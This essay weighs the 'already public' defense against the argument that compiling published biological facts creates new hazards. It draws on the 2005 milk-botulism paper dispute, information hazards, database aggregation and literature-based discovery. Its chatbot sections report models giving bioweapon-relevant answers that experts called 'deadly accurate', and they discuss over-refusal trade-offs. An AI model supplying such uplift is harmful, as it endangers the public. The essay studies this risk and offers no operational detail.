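# Public Biological Information: The "Already Public" Defense and the Hazard of Compilation

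## Two arguments about published biology

Biologists publish most of what they learn, including a great deal about the organisms that cause disease, because doctors, vaccine developers and health agencies need that knowledge. Some of it could also help a person who wanted to make a biological weapon, and people have long disagreed about whether repeating it is dangerous. When someone objects that a paper, a report or a chatbot answer could help an attacker, whoever produced it may use the already-public defense, which is that repeating published information adds no meaningful risk. The opposing view is the compilation argument, which holds that facts that are harmless one by one can become hazardous once somebody gathers and organizes them.

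In January 2018, biosecurity experts feared that a new virology paper had given terrorists and hostile states a how-to guide, according to *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. David Evans, the University of Alberta virologist who led the work, answered, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field." He added that calling the paper a blueprint implied that other scientists could not have done the same, when many could. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), the geneticist Kevin Esvelt agreed that the underlying capability was hardly a secret to specialists, but said that most people would never have made the connection if news coverage of the paper had not made it for them. The two men barely disagreed on the facts, but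 Evans was thinking of his colleagues and Esvelt of everyone else.

Chatbots have revived this exchange. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that scientists showed reporters more than a dozen chatbot conversations they considered dangerous. A Google spokesperson said the company's biology experts had judged some of them, from an earlier model, to be publicly available information and not harmful. OpenAI's spokesperson said that, according to public reports, a man arrested by police in India had looked for information already accessible online. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, instead said that plausible-sounding text is far from what a person would need in order to act. Whether information is public and whether it is enough to act on are separate questions, though people often conflate them.

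### Dual use and information hazards

Under the World Health Organization's 2022 guidance, as BioSpectrum India summarized it in *Global guidance framework for responsible use of life sciences* (2022), research is dual use when it has a clear benefit but someone could misuse it to harm people, animals, agriculture or the environment. That definition covers a lot of biology. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no clear line separates knowledge that could only do harm from knowledge that is safe to release, and that new findings often build step by step on work that is already open. Calling a fact dual use therefore describes its possible uses but does not settle how much danger one more copy of it would bring.

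Official rules give limited help. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such work, and that journals' checks on manuscripts are voluntary and inconsistent. In the United States, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the federal health preparedness office, says that a new policy replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research on July 20, 2026. The new policy centres on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, and on certain research abroad. It also tells scientists who seek federal money to consider "informational" risks alongside biological and physical ones, and suggests that editors consider stricter review for some manuscripts (United States Government,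 2026). But its gain-of-function categories cover research with a biological agent, so they do not seem to cover a person who only collects other people's published results.

The broader concept of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may do harm or enable someone to do it. The definition excludes false information, however damaging, and includes no judgment about what to suppress. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways knowledge can hurt people and expressly left open how those harms compare with the benefits.

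Bostrom's catalogue includes hazards from specific data, hazards from general ideas, and what he called attention hazards. Drawing attention to an especially potent possibility can raise the risk even when the ideas and data behind it are already "known". Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the best one, and anyone who points to the promising ones shortens that task. If he is right, repeating a true statement can be hazardous even if it was published long ago.

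### What "public" can mean

Much of the quarrel turns on the word "public", which people use for at least five different conditions:

1. Published. Somebody has put the information in a journal, a book, a thesis or a web page.
2. Accessible. A person can obtain it without paying or asking permission.
3. Findable. A person who does not already know that it exists can come across it with reasonable effort.
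4. Understandable. The reader can follow it. Lewis and colleagues observe that professional jargon, which scientists read easily, can keep others out.
5. Usable by a given person. The reader has the skill, equipment and money to act on it. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, the practical kind that people learn by doing or by working beside others, and Lewis and colleagues note that scientific papers seldom convey it.

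A paywalled paper is published but not accessible, and a free thesis with an uninformative title is accessible but, for most purposes, impossible to find. Publication depends only on the document, as does free access, more or less, but whether someone can find, understand or use the document depends on the person. When Evans said "well-known in the field", he was referring to virologists, for whom his material may well have met all five conditions. When a company says that an answer was "accessible online", it has established the second condition but not the last three.

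### Counterfactual availability and added risk

To show what a particular release changed, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Showing that the information is public in one of these senses is not enough. Counterfactual availability is how easily a given person could have got the same information, in usable form, without the release.

Convergence Analysis, a group that works on catastrophic risks, proposed a similar idea earlier in a guide for researchers. Under the guide, researchers first assess the "potency" of a piece of information, which is roughly how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. If the potency is high, they consider its "counterfactual rarity", meaning how few people already know the information or would soon learn it anyway. The knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent, but hiding it now would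 achieve nothing, so the guide recommends working on other barriers, such as control of nuclear materials. Counterfactual rarity depends on the number of people who know something, while counterfactual availability is assessed for one person at a time, a difference that matters when the people who know it are not the ones who might misuse it.

Pearl (2026) offers a journalist's version of the test in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Members of the militant group Boko Haram had reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and Pearl remarked that a reputable book on the subject would probably have helped them too. That may be true, but the book's existence shows only that the advice was published. Counterfactual availability depends on whether those men would have learned of the book, got hold of it and been able to read it.

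The comparison fits in a simple formula:

added risk = (probability of harm with the release − probability of harm without it) × size of the harm

Suppose that a common front-door lock has a weakness. Locksmiths learn about it in training, a trade manual covers it, and scattered posts on hobby forums mention it, some of them wrongly. Then somebody writes a single clear page about it. Two burglars are set on robbing the same house, where the loss would be $5,000. (All the numbers are invented.) One used to be a locksmith. His chance of getting in is 60% without the page and 61% with it, so the page adds a risk of 0.01 × $5,000, or $50. The other has never opened a lock without a key, and the page raises his chance from 2% to 12%. For him the same page adds a risk of 0.10 × $5,000, or $500, which is ten times as much.

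The expert could instead gain more than the novice. If the technique takes a trained hand, the novice may understand the page perfectly and still fail, so his chance stays at 2%. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, made a similar point to reporters in a story carried by The Star. He compared a virus to a Swiss watch, doubted that a do-it-yourself person could take one apart and put it back together, and said that AI in the hands of experienced people worried him more. Whether the expert or the novice gains more is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what each of them was missing.

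The number of people of each kind also matters. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, defenders can widely share hazards that are easy to discover, since such attackers probably know them already or would soon work them out. Publicizing even an easy discovery can be risky if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because plenty of them would never have made it alone.

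Added risk can be negative. If householders read the page and change their locks, the probability of a burglary falls. Lewis and colleagues cite this kind of warning as one reason secrecy can backfire. The formula leaves out other benefits, such as what an apprentice locksmith learns from the page, so anyone deciding whether to publish would have to weigh those separately.

It is hard to estimate how much a publication adds to the expected harm from biological weapons. The story in The Star counts a few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970, far too few to show how one more document changes the probability of an attack. An attack could also kill millions of people. Two people may agree that publishing a document changes the probability only very slightly and still disagree about the expected harm, because a very small probability multiplied by a very large number of deaths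 need not be small.

### Search cost

Search cost is the time, skill and money a person needs to find, select, verify and combine public information. Finding means locating the sources, in this case the trade manual and the forum posts. Selecting means picking out the few passages that apply to this lock from the many that apply to others, and Bostrom's "search task" describes this step most directly. Verifying means telling the correct posts from the mistaken ones, which is hard for the person who needs the posts. Combining means putting the remaining pieces in an order that works and noticing if one is missing.

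A single release may reduce some of this work and leave the rest. A bare reading list helps the reader find information and perhaps select it. With a careful expert review, the reader doesn't have to verify the information either. A chatbot may find, select and combine information in seconds, yet leave the verifying to a reader who can't do it. The same search also takes some people more effort than others. The locksmith needs almost none because he did the work years ago in training, which is why the page barely changed his chances.

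### The two arguments

The already-public defense applies to a release that contains only what others have published. It holds that anyone with the training to use the information could have found the originals, and anyone without the training could not use it in either form. The release therefore barely changes the probability of harm, and the added risk is close to zero however terrible the harm would be. Restraint, on the other hand, would hinder teaching, medicine and defense against disease, which rely on the same information, and the sceptics in The Star's story warn that limiting what AI models can do in biology could hold back lifesaving discoveries. Evans used similar reasoning in 2018, as the National Academy of Sciences had in 2005 when it published a disputed paper on botulinum toxin.

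The compilation argument starts from the work of gathering scattered facts. Whoever compiles them does the finding, selecting, verifying and combining once, so later readers don't have to. A text with no new facts may therefore give a particular reader something he did not have and would not have produced. The extremism research network GNET raised this worry about a set of chatbot answers that were broadly consistent with the published literature, saying that what mattered was the "aggregation and accessibility" of legitimate knowledge. Esvelt adds that each citation of a public hazard looks nearly harmless but contributes to a tragedy of the commons, in which many small and individually excusable acts leave dangerous details within everyone's reach. (He deliberately left the references out of his own paragraph on the subject.) American secrecy law has long contained a related idea, the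 mosaic doctrine, which lets agencies withhold individually harmless items because together they would reveal something damaging.

Both sides could accept the formula, but they disagree mainly about how probable harm would be without the release. Defenders think it would be almost as probable as with the release, while critics think it would be less probable, at least for some people. Part of that disagreement is about whether the effort of searching stops anyone or only delays them, and whether a language model reduces that effort much more than an ordinary web search already does. Another part is about whether attackers lack information or instead lack skill, materials and organization, in which case a better-arranged text would do little for them. The estimate of added risk also depends on the baseline, the set of tools and sources used for comparison. A chatbot's answer may add a good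 deal compared with a library but very little compared with last year's chatbot. There is also a legal question about whether a government may treat a collection as more sensitive than its parts, and whether it may do so when the collector is a private citizen. Even someone who grants that a compilation is dangerous has to ask whether withholding it would work, since other people can assemble the same facts and, as Bostrom warns, a clumsy attempt at concealment can show an adversary where to look.

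## The case that published facts add no further risk

In 2005, the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the American government, offered one of the most fully argued versions of the already-public defense. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and his doctoral student Yifan Liu had mathematically modeled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. They estimated that such an attack could poison hundreds of thousands of people and compared ways to prevent one. The academy's journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), accepted the paper and planned to publish it in late May, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the academy not to.

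### The dispute over the milk paper

Stewart Simonson, the HHS assistant secretary for public health emergencies, called the paper "a road map for terrorists" in a letter to the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* (2005). Simonson objected to its detail about weak points in the supply chain and amounts of toxin, and warned of serious consequences for public health and national security. PNAS held the paper back while the two sides talked, which the journal had never done before. According to Campbell, in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, it had handled more than 100 papers involving the most dangerous class of biological agents without delaying, changing or refusing any on security grounds.

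HHS had known about the work for months. Wein had presented his findings to senior officials in September 2004, according to Rigoglioso (2005), who covered the research for Stanford's business school. Fox News' *Report Terrorists May Target Milk Supply* says Wein told reporters that he had later sent the paper to an HHS official who asked for it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem. But an HHS spokesperson quoted in a newsletter from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon said that Wein had promised to come back to the department when he submitted the paper, and never did.

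Whoever was right, the paper was no secret by the time Simonson wrote. Journalists had copies, and on May 30, during the delay, Wein described the scenario himself in a New York Times op-ed (Federation of American Scientists, 2005). PNAS published the paper on June 28, after a four-week delay. *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* (McCook) quotes Alberts's editorial as saying that the paper ran "as originally accepted". HHS still disagreed. Its spokesmen said that the consequences could be dire and that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with them.

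Alberts wrote in his editorial that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about how much toxin to use, and that the other critical facts were "immediately accessible on the World Wide Web through a simple Google search". Reason's *Bioterrorism*, which supported him, described such a search. Searching for the toxin's name alone brought up a medical journal article about its use as a weapon, though in a different kind of attack.

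That result is good evidence that some of the information was published, free to read and easy to find for someone who knew what to look for. But the search started from the toxin's name, which a newcomer might not have thought of. It also doesn't show how long he would have needed to collect the remaining facts, or whether he would have thought of connecting them with milk.

Alberts and his supporters had several reasons for publishing, and refuting one does not refute the rest. Some are arguments that publication adds no risk, while others are arguments that secrecy would be worse than the risk publication adds.

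### What a capable attacker would gain

The simplest reason is that the paper would make no difference to anyone able to carry out such an attack. Someone trained to produce a dangerous toxin can find the same facts with a search engine, and a few hours of reading would be a tiny part of the work.

Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, and George Smith of GlobalSecurity.org reached a similar conclusion while criticizing the paper. In a rejoinder that FAS posted, they denied that the paper was a road map and called it a mathematical model built on a "thin supposition" about what terrorists can do. They doubted that any known terrorist group could make or buy the toxin in the amounts that Wein assumed. If they were right, hardly any readers could use the paper for harm, and the few who could did not need it.

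In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association complained that debate about such papers tends to end with someone saying that terrorists already know it all. He asked readers to also consider misguided or mentally ill citizens, who might copy what they saw in the news. Alberts's argument about web searches does not cover these people, because they would not have gone looking for the information.

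His evidence for copycats is thin. It consists mainly of theories that publicity spread carjackings and school shootings, plus a count of 44,000 search results for "copycat" together with "Columbine", which shows only that people write about the two together. One of the scholars he quotes says that nobody knows how news coverage and copycat crime are related. But the same passage gives him some support, because it reports that coverage seems to influence how criminals commit a crime more than whether they want to. The defense leaves out this kind of reader, who already means harm and picks up a method from the news.

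Still, a toxin attack is much harder to copy than a carjacking, which takes very little preparation. If Leitenberg and Smith are right about terrorists' abilities, most of Detlefsen's copycats would fail however much they had read. His objection is therefore strongest when the act is easy to carry out once somebody has thought of it.

Detlefsen also said that the scenario was old. The Food and Drug Administration had raised it with the dairy industry in 2002, and government scientists had studied something like it in the 1950s. He meant that insiders knew about it, and he described exercises with the government in which participants like himself sometimes had to sign nondisclosure agreements. His remark doesn't concede Alberts's point, because officials and dairy executives can know about a threat for years without the public knowing.

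### Lost secrecy and unwanted attention

Withholding a text can reduce risk only if it changes who gets the information. By June 2005, it was doubtful that withholding the milk paper would do so. PNAS could have dropped the paper, but it could not recall the copies that scientists and reporters held, let alone Wein's article in the Times. Defenders of publication could add that the facts behind the model would have stayed online anyway.

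This reason depends on timing. It is strong for a text that is already in circulation and weak for one that only its authors and reviewers have seen, even when both contain the same public facts. It would also let an author defeat any request to wait by publishing the main points somewhere else in the meantime, which is roughly what happened here. (Wein had no duty to stay silent, and he said afterwards that PNAS had been right to delay the paper and listen to the government.)

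Trying to suppress a text can also draw attention to it, as Bostrom warned. CNN reported HHS's protest before the paper was published. Detlefsen counted coverage in more than 500 newspapers worldwide and 282,000 search results for "Wein" and "milk".

He presented those numbers as the damage done by publication, but a defender could blame HHS instead, because a mathematical paper in a scientific journal would probably have attracted much less notice on its own. Wein's own article in the Times also drew attention at about the same time, so the counts can't show how much of the notice was due to the paper, to HHS or to Wein's article.

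### Help for defenders

Alberts devoted much of his editorial to the benefits of publishing. He argued that other scientists would be able to correct the analysis, and that good ideas for defense, such as a better test for the toxin in milk, often come from people whom no official would have thought to consult. He also worried that if only government contractors did this work, in secret, the government might badly overestimate or underestimate a danger, and no outsider would be able to point out the mistake.

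Wein had a more political aim, which was to get the public to press policy-makers to go beyond the government's voluntary security guidelines for milk producers. A blogger took his side in Crooked Timber's *Protecting the nation's milk supply* (2005), saying any system administrator knows that voluntary compliance and "security-through-obscurity" protect very little.

Publication may reduce risk if it leads to better safeguards, as it did when the householders in the earlier example changed their locks. The events of 2005 support part of this hope. Leitenberg and Smith published a severe critique, calculating that uncertainty in three of Wein's assumptions could make his estimates a billion times too high. Detlefsen cited two studies done with milk that contradicted one of those assumptions, which Wein had based on research into other foods. But Detlefsen admitted, "in fairness to Wein",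 that neither milk study was public. Secrecy had left Wein and Liu with the wrong evidence, much as Alberts feared it would leave the government.

Other details fit the argument less well. The academy learned in private talks with HHS, not from open criticism, that the industry had improved its processing since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Leitenberg and Smith wrote that, about a year before their critique, processors had quietly made a change of the kind Wein recommended, so publication cannot have caused it. Corrections also do not always reach the people who heard the original warning. The New York Times turned down the two critics' reply, saying it did not print rebuttals on its opinion page. The Institute of Medicine volume's editors remarked that people had given considerably less attention to whether Wein's conclusion was valid than to whether it threatened national security.

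### A line officials cannot stretch

The Commission on Scientific Communication and National Security, a panel of senior scientists and former national security officials, made its recommendations in the same month as the milk dispute. According to FAS's summary, it said the government should either classify research properly or leave its circulation as unrestricted as possible. The commission acknowledged that adversaries might benefit from openness, but judged openness so important to American security and other national goals that it "warrants the risk".

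Such a rule is appealing because it limits officials' power to restrict information just because it worries them. To classify a document, officials have to follow a procedure and meet a legal standard. Vaguer labels, such as "sensitive but unclassified", require much less, and restrictions that begin with information about weapons may spread to information that is embarrassing or bad for business.

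Detlefsen's own proposal shows how easily this could happen. He wanted a vetting system, with due process, that could stop the publication of findings useful for an attack. But he also counted needless consumer fear as a harm of disclosure, since frightened people might stop buying milk. A board that accepted that definition of harm could suppress an accurate paper because it hurt dairy sales. A test of public availability is much harder to misuse in this way. California's law on the most advanced AI models includes a version of that test, which excludes publicly accessible information.

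A firm line also means accepting some dangerous texts that nobody has classified. PNAS had reviewed the milk paper for security risks under a statement that it and other journals adopted in 2003. But Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, that the statement was not enough. She wanted "real guidelines" for judging manuscripts.

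Alberts was less absolute than the commission. His journal put the paper through a security review, delayed it and discussed it with the government, and he proposed that a new federal biosecurity board use the paper as a case study. If public availability settled the question by itself, the journal would only have needed to check that the information was already public.

### The same defense for chatbots

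AI companies have used a shorter form of the argument, as Google did in April 2026 about some of the transcripts scientists had shared with The New York Times. But The Star also reports that, according to a company spokesperson, Google's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including a request for a laboratory protocol. This suggests that Google wants more than proof of publication before it lets a model answer. It doesn't prove that the old answers were dangerous, since Google may have just become more careful.

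OpenAI gave two replies that are easy to confuse. In the case of the man arrested in India, it said only that the information was already online. Its reply about one of Kevin Esvelt's exchanges with ChatGPT made a claim about added risk, that the example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

OpenAI's own safety rules use the same standard as its reply to Esvelt. *GPT-5*, the document released with the model in 2025, defines high biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Public facts, well chosen and clearly explained, could in principle give a novice such help, so saying that the facts were online is not enough by OpenAI's own standard.

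Anthropic's reply did not depend on whether the information was published. Alexandra Sanderford distinguished between plausible text and what a person would need to act, a distinction that applies whether or not the text is new. By that reasoning, an answer made up entirely of published facts would be a problem if somebody could act on it. She also said that Anthropic had set its models to refuse biological questions aggressively, "accepting some over-refusal", which a company relying on the already-public defense would have little reason to do.

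Outsiders can hardly check any of these replies. Alberts was defending a finished paper that anyone could read and compare with the web, whereas the Times withheld the most dangerous parts of the transcripts, for good reason. It did show them to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine a plan. As reported, neither expert compared the chatbot with a web search. People using a search engine have to supply the question, so David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, came closer to that comparison when he said it had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask.

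The Wall Street Journal renewed the argument on July 25, 2026, when it reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the answers. Experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and American law did not require it to. The company replied that its models are set to reject harmful requests and that it can refer real threats to the police, according to *ChatGPT и биооружие*, a Russian-language report on the story.

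The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says it remains unclear whether chatbots create a new risk by delivering fast, tailored knowledge or only make existing information easier to find. The experts' verdict on accuracy does not settle this, because a dangerously accurate answer might match a textbook word for word. The two possibilities also overlap, since making information easier to find creates a new risk if it helps someone who would otherwise have given up. Researchers try to measure whether such people exist, and how much a model helps them, in trials with internet-only control groups.

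Some of Alberts's reasons apply poorly to a chatbot. He expected strangers to read the milk paper, find its mistakes and think of better defenses, but only the user reads a private answer, so no critic corrects it and no state official learns of a danger from it. Secrecy can also sometimes be restored, because a company can change what its model will answer, although older versions often remain available. Chatbot answers have different benefits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. That is a serious reason to accept some risk in answering questions about biology, but it doesn't support the claim that the risk is zero.

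### If nothing was new, what did the paper add?

The already-public defense is awkward to use on behalf of a scientific paper, because journals publish research that contributes something. If Wein and Liu had only repeated what a simple search would find, PNAS would have had no reason to publish their paper, and certainly no reason to quarrel with the government over it.

Defenders answered that the new part was useful for prevention. The model let Wein and Liu compare safeguards and estimate their cost. Wein estimated that routine testing would add about one cent to the price of a half-gallon of milk. The Center for Effective Government's *Homeland unsecured*, which denied that the paper was a handbook for terrorists, listed other lessons. For instance, stockpiling enough treatment for a large attack would be exorbitant, so Wein and Liu thought it wiser to invest in fast tests. They also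 suggested security standards for the food industry modelled on international standards for quality management.

An official choosing between defensive measures needs to know how they compare across the whole system, including what a test costs per gallon, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. On this view, arranging already published facts in a new way mostly helped the people trying to stop an attack.

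This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original claim by granting that someone can combine public facts to produce new knowledge. Alberts likewise wrote in the editorial that "science advances through the combination of knowledge in unexpected ways". He was explaining why scientists should see each other's work. But if combining facts can help a scientist, he needs a further reason to think it cannot help an attacker.

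After the botulism report was published, HHS spokesman Marc Wolfson objected to "this information being packaged the way it was", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005). Showing that a web search turns up the separate facts does not answer his objection to the packaging. An analysis of where safeguards would do the most good can also show an attacker which missing ones matter most.

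The defenders' best reply comes from Leitenberg and Smith, who argue that a comparison of safeguards, however well packaged, is of no use to terrorists who cannot get the toxin. That may well be true, but it would be just as true if the paper had been full of secrets, because it depends on what attackers are able to do. It also conflicts with Wein's warnings, in which a lone terrorist gets the toxin without much trouble. The more realistic his scenario was, the more the country needed his analysis, and the harder it is to believe that the analysis was worthless to an attacker.

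## The case that gathered facts can be more dangerous than scattered ones

The HHS spokesman objected to the packaging of the milk paper but did not explain what packaging can add to facts that anyone could look up. In the earlier lock example, the person who wrote the single clear page selected, checked and ordered what others had written. He may also have replaced locksmiths' terms with ordinary words, and may have noticed something that no source stated. Suppose that, according to the manual, the maker fixed the weakness in 2009, and that, according to a local history site, a builder fitted that maker's locks throughout an estate in 2008. Then every house on the estate probably has the bad lock.

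A compiler who selects, corrects, orders and translates posts saves readers work that they could in principle have done themselves. If he also draws an inference, he gives them a statement they could not have found by searching, because nobody had written it down. The compilation argument applies only to competent compilations, because a compiler can do all of this badly. If he keeps a wrong post and drops a right one, burglars who trust his page may do worse than burglars who never saw it.

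Translation gets less notice than the other jobs. Jargon keeps some outsiders away for now, but a plain-language summary removes it for every reader at once. Lewis and colleagues warn that such barriers may not last as scientific writing becomes more accessible.

### A telephone book that is secret only as a whole

Computer scientists faced the same problem when they designed databases to hold both secret and ordinary information. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the American government's National Computer Security Center, distinguishes between aggregation and inference. Aggregation is a problem when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, and inference is a problem when a user allowed to see only the less sensitive items can deduce a secret from them.

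The standard example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Marks, Motro and Jajodia, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, describe an agency that gives callers individual entries but classifies the whole book. A caller learns how to reach one person, but somebody with the whole book can sort it by division and building and count how many people work in each. No entry contains those totals, so the danger of the whole book comes from what a reader can infer from it. Ashby and colleagues report that most rules protecting large collections of similar items exist to prevent such inferences.

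Their clearest example involves a communications network. Knowing about one or two broken circuits doesn't help an adversary much, but a list of every broken circuit may show that the whole network temporarily depends on a single link. A small collection can also be sensitive. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless, while the fact that this employee earns that salary is private. If a biological hazard works this way, one sentence that connects two facts could be more dangerous than a long bibliography.

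Marks and colleagues tried to control aggregation with a database that counted how many entries from a sensitive group each user had seen and refused further requests above a limit. They then found two ways around it. Suppose the secret is who works in room 307 of building 1. A user could request the names of everyone in building 1 and everyone in any room numbered 307, then see which names appear on both lists. Or the user could take the list for building 1 and cross off the people in its other rooms. The system allowed each request because none was a direct request for the secret. Their remedy was to also count partial requests that returned names that might belong to the protected group.

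That remedy works because every request goes through one database. Nobody keeps a count of requests for published science, where a reader can get each item from a different place.

Inference also depends on what readers already know. Ashby and colleagues note that many researchers made the problem manageable by assuming that users reason only from what is in the database, whereas a real adversary would also use common sense and specialist knowledge. So nobody can tell what a compilation reveals by inspecting only the compilation. In their guide to sharing information about biological risks, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish mention a related category, information that becomes hazardous only after somebody takes a few more logical steps. They found it too abstract to develop, understandably, since almost any fact in biology is a few steps away from something dangerous if one chooses the steps freely.

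### Undiscovered public knowledge

The best evidence that published facts can together reveal something nobody has published comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed, without examining any patients, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts that he compared the titles of articles about the disease with those of articles about fish oil. Raynaud's researchers had found that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, tended to clump, and fish oil researchers had found that the oil reduced both.

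*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the general pattern. One set of articles shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and a person who read both would suspect that A affects C. If the two sets never cite each other and no later article cites them together, perhaps nobody has read both. The paper limits this claim to the printed record, since someone might have had the idea privately and never written it down.

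Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) quotes his description of scientific literature as "a vast mosaic of undiscovered connections". He meant it as encouragement, but the mosaic doctrine in American secrecy law treats the possibility of making such connections as a danger.

Doctors soon tested the idea about fish oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took fish oil or olive oil capsules. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47 in the fish oil group. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not linked to another disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose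 Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not benefit.

*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) argues that an early report of the trial supported Swanson's method. The report did support the connection, at least for some patients. But the trial's abstract gives a physiological reason for trying fish oil and does not mention Swanson, so the doctors may have thought of it independently. If they did, his synthesis was correct and new in print but had little effect on when anyone tested it. A dangerous synthesis could be redundant in the same way.

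The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subjects. A thousand subjects make 499,500 pairs, and two thousand make almost two million. Most of those pairs are worthless. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports that a text-mining program ranked fish oil 1,025th among the substances and conditions that published articles indirectly linked to Raynaud's. A more elaborate ranking put it 1,512th. Swanson had not searched that way, but the result shows how little a complete list of possible connections helps someone who can't tell which ones matter.

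Swanson and Smalheiser wrote software to help with the search, but still thought that recognizing a meaningful connection took a high level of expertise in the subject. That makes an unskilled attacker working alone less likely to find one. This protection weakens once an expert publishes the connection, because understanding a finished argument takes much less skill than finding it.

Their method could also uncover harms. Clinical evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link in the literature suggesting that another of the drug's effects might worsen patients' thinking, and they alerted neuroscientists.

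Biosecurity has at least one possible counterpart. In 2001 Australian researchers published a mousepox experiment whose result alarmed people who worried about smallpox. Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Results are easier to call predictable in hindsight, but if that group was right, earlier research had already implied the alarming result.

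An inference from the literature is also only a guess until somebody tests it. A clinical trial of Swanson's idea showed that it held for some patients and not for others. An attacker who combined two papers in the same way would have an untested hypothesis, which may be less useful to him than a dull fact that several laboratories have confirmed.

### Attention without new facts

A text can raise the risk just by selecting facts, without inferring anything or even gathering much. Bostrom described this as an attention hazard. The reader could have found every fact in the text himself, but he learns which of many facts a well-informed person considers important.

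Bostrom notes that the better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. Concealment can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Lewis and colleagues write that when states publicly renounced biological weapons at Geneva, Japan took this as a sign that the Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own program. They say American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda in a similar way. In both cases, the impression that powerful governments took the weapons seriously was enough, and no one had to share technical facts.

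Attention can also mislead an attacker. If Leitenberg and Smith were right that no known terrorist group could get enough toxin for the attack Wein described, anyone drawn to the idea by the publicity would have wasted his time. Attention is dangerous when it draws an attacker to something he could do and would not otherwise have chosen. Someone who warns about a threat often doesn't know whether it meets either condition.

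### The hardest missing piece

Lewis and colleagues offer rules of thumb for judging which information is most hazardous. They reason that many harmful projects require several pieces of information, so one piece is less hazardous if many of the others are still unknown. They consider the piece that is hardest to discover the most hazardous, because supplying it does the most to make the whole project easier. That piece could be an experimental result, a technique with many uses, or tacit knowledge of how to carry out a procedure.

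They also advise asking whether information could substitute for something an attacker lacks, and whether a cheaper technique will soon make a harmless fact more useful. They say information is high-risk only if it provides a significant capacity for harm beyond what is "already widely available". That condition gives the already-public defense some weight, but it leaves open whether a published fact that is very hard to find counts as widely available.

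An invented calculation shows what a compilation might add. Suppose that a difficult project depends on five facts, and that one wrong fact is enough to ruin it. A person who gathers the facts by himself has a 0.7 probability of getting each one right. If he uses a carefully checked compilation, the probability is 0.95 for each. If the errors are independent, the chances that he has all five right are:

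alone: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

with the compilation: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So the compilation raises his chance of having a complete and correct set from about 17% to about 77%, even though none of the facts is new and he would probably have got any one of them right without help. The increase is large because every step has to be right, so small improvements in reliability multiply.

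Suppose that even with all five facts correct he has only a 2% chance of carrying the project out, because it also takes skill, equipment and luck. The compilation then raises his overall chance of success from about 0.34% to about 1.55%. That is more than four times as high, but the absolute increase is only 1.2 percentage points, or roughly one extra success in every 83 attempts. It is therefore accurate to describe the same compilation either as quadrupling the risk or as adding about one percentage point to it.

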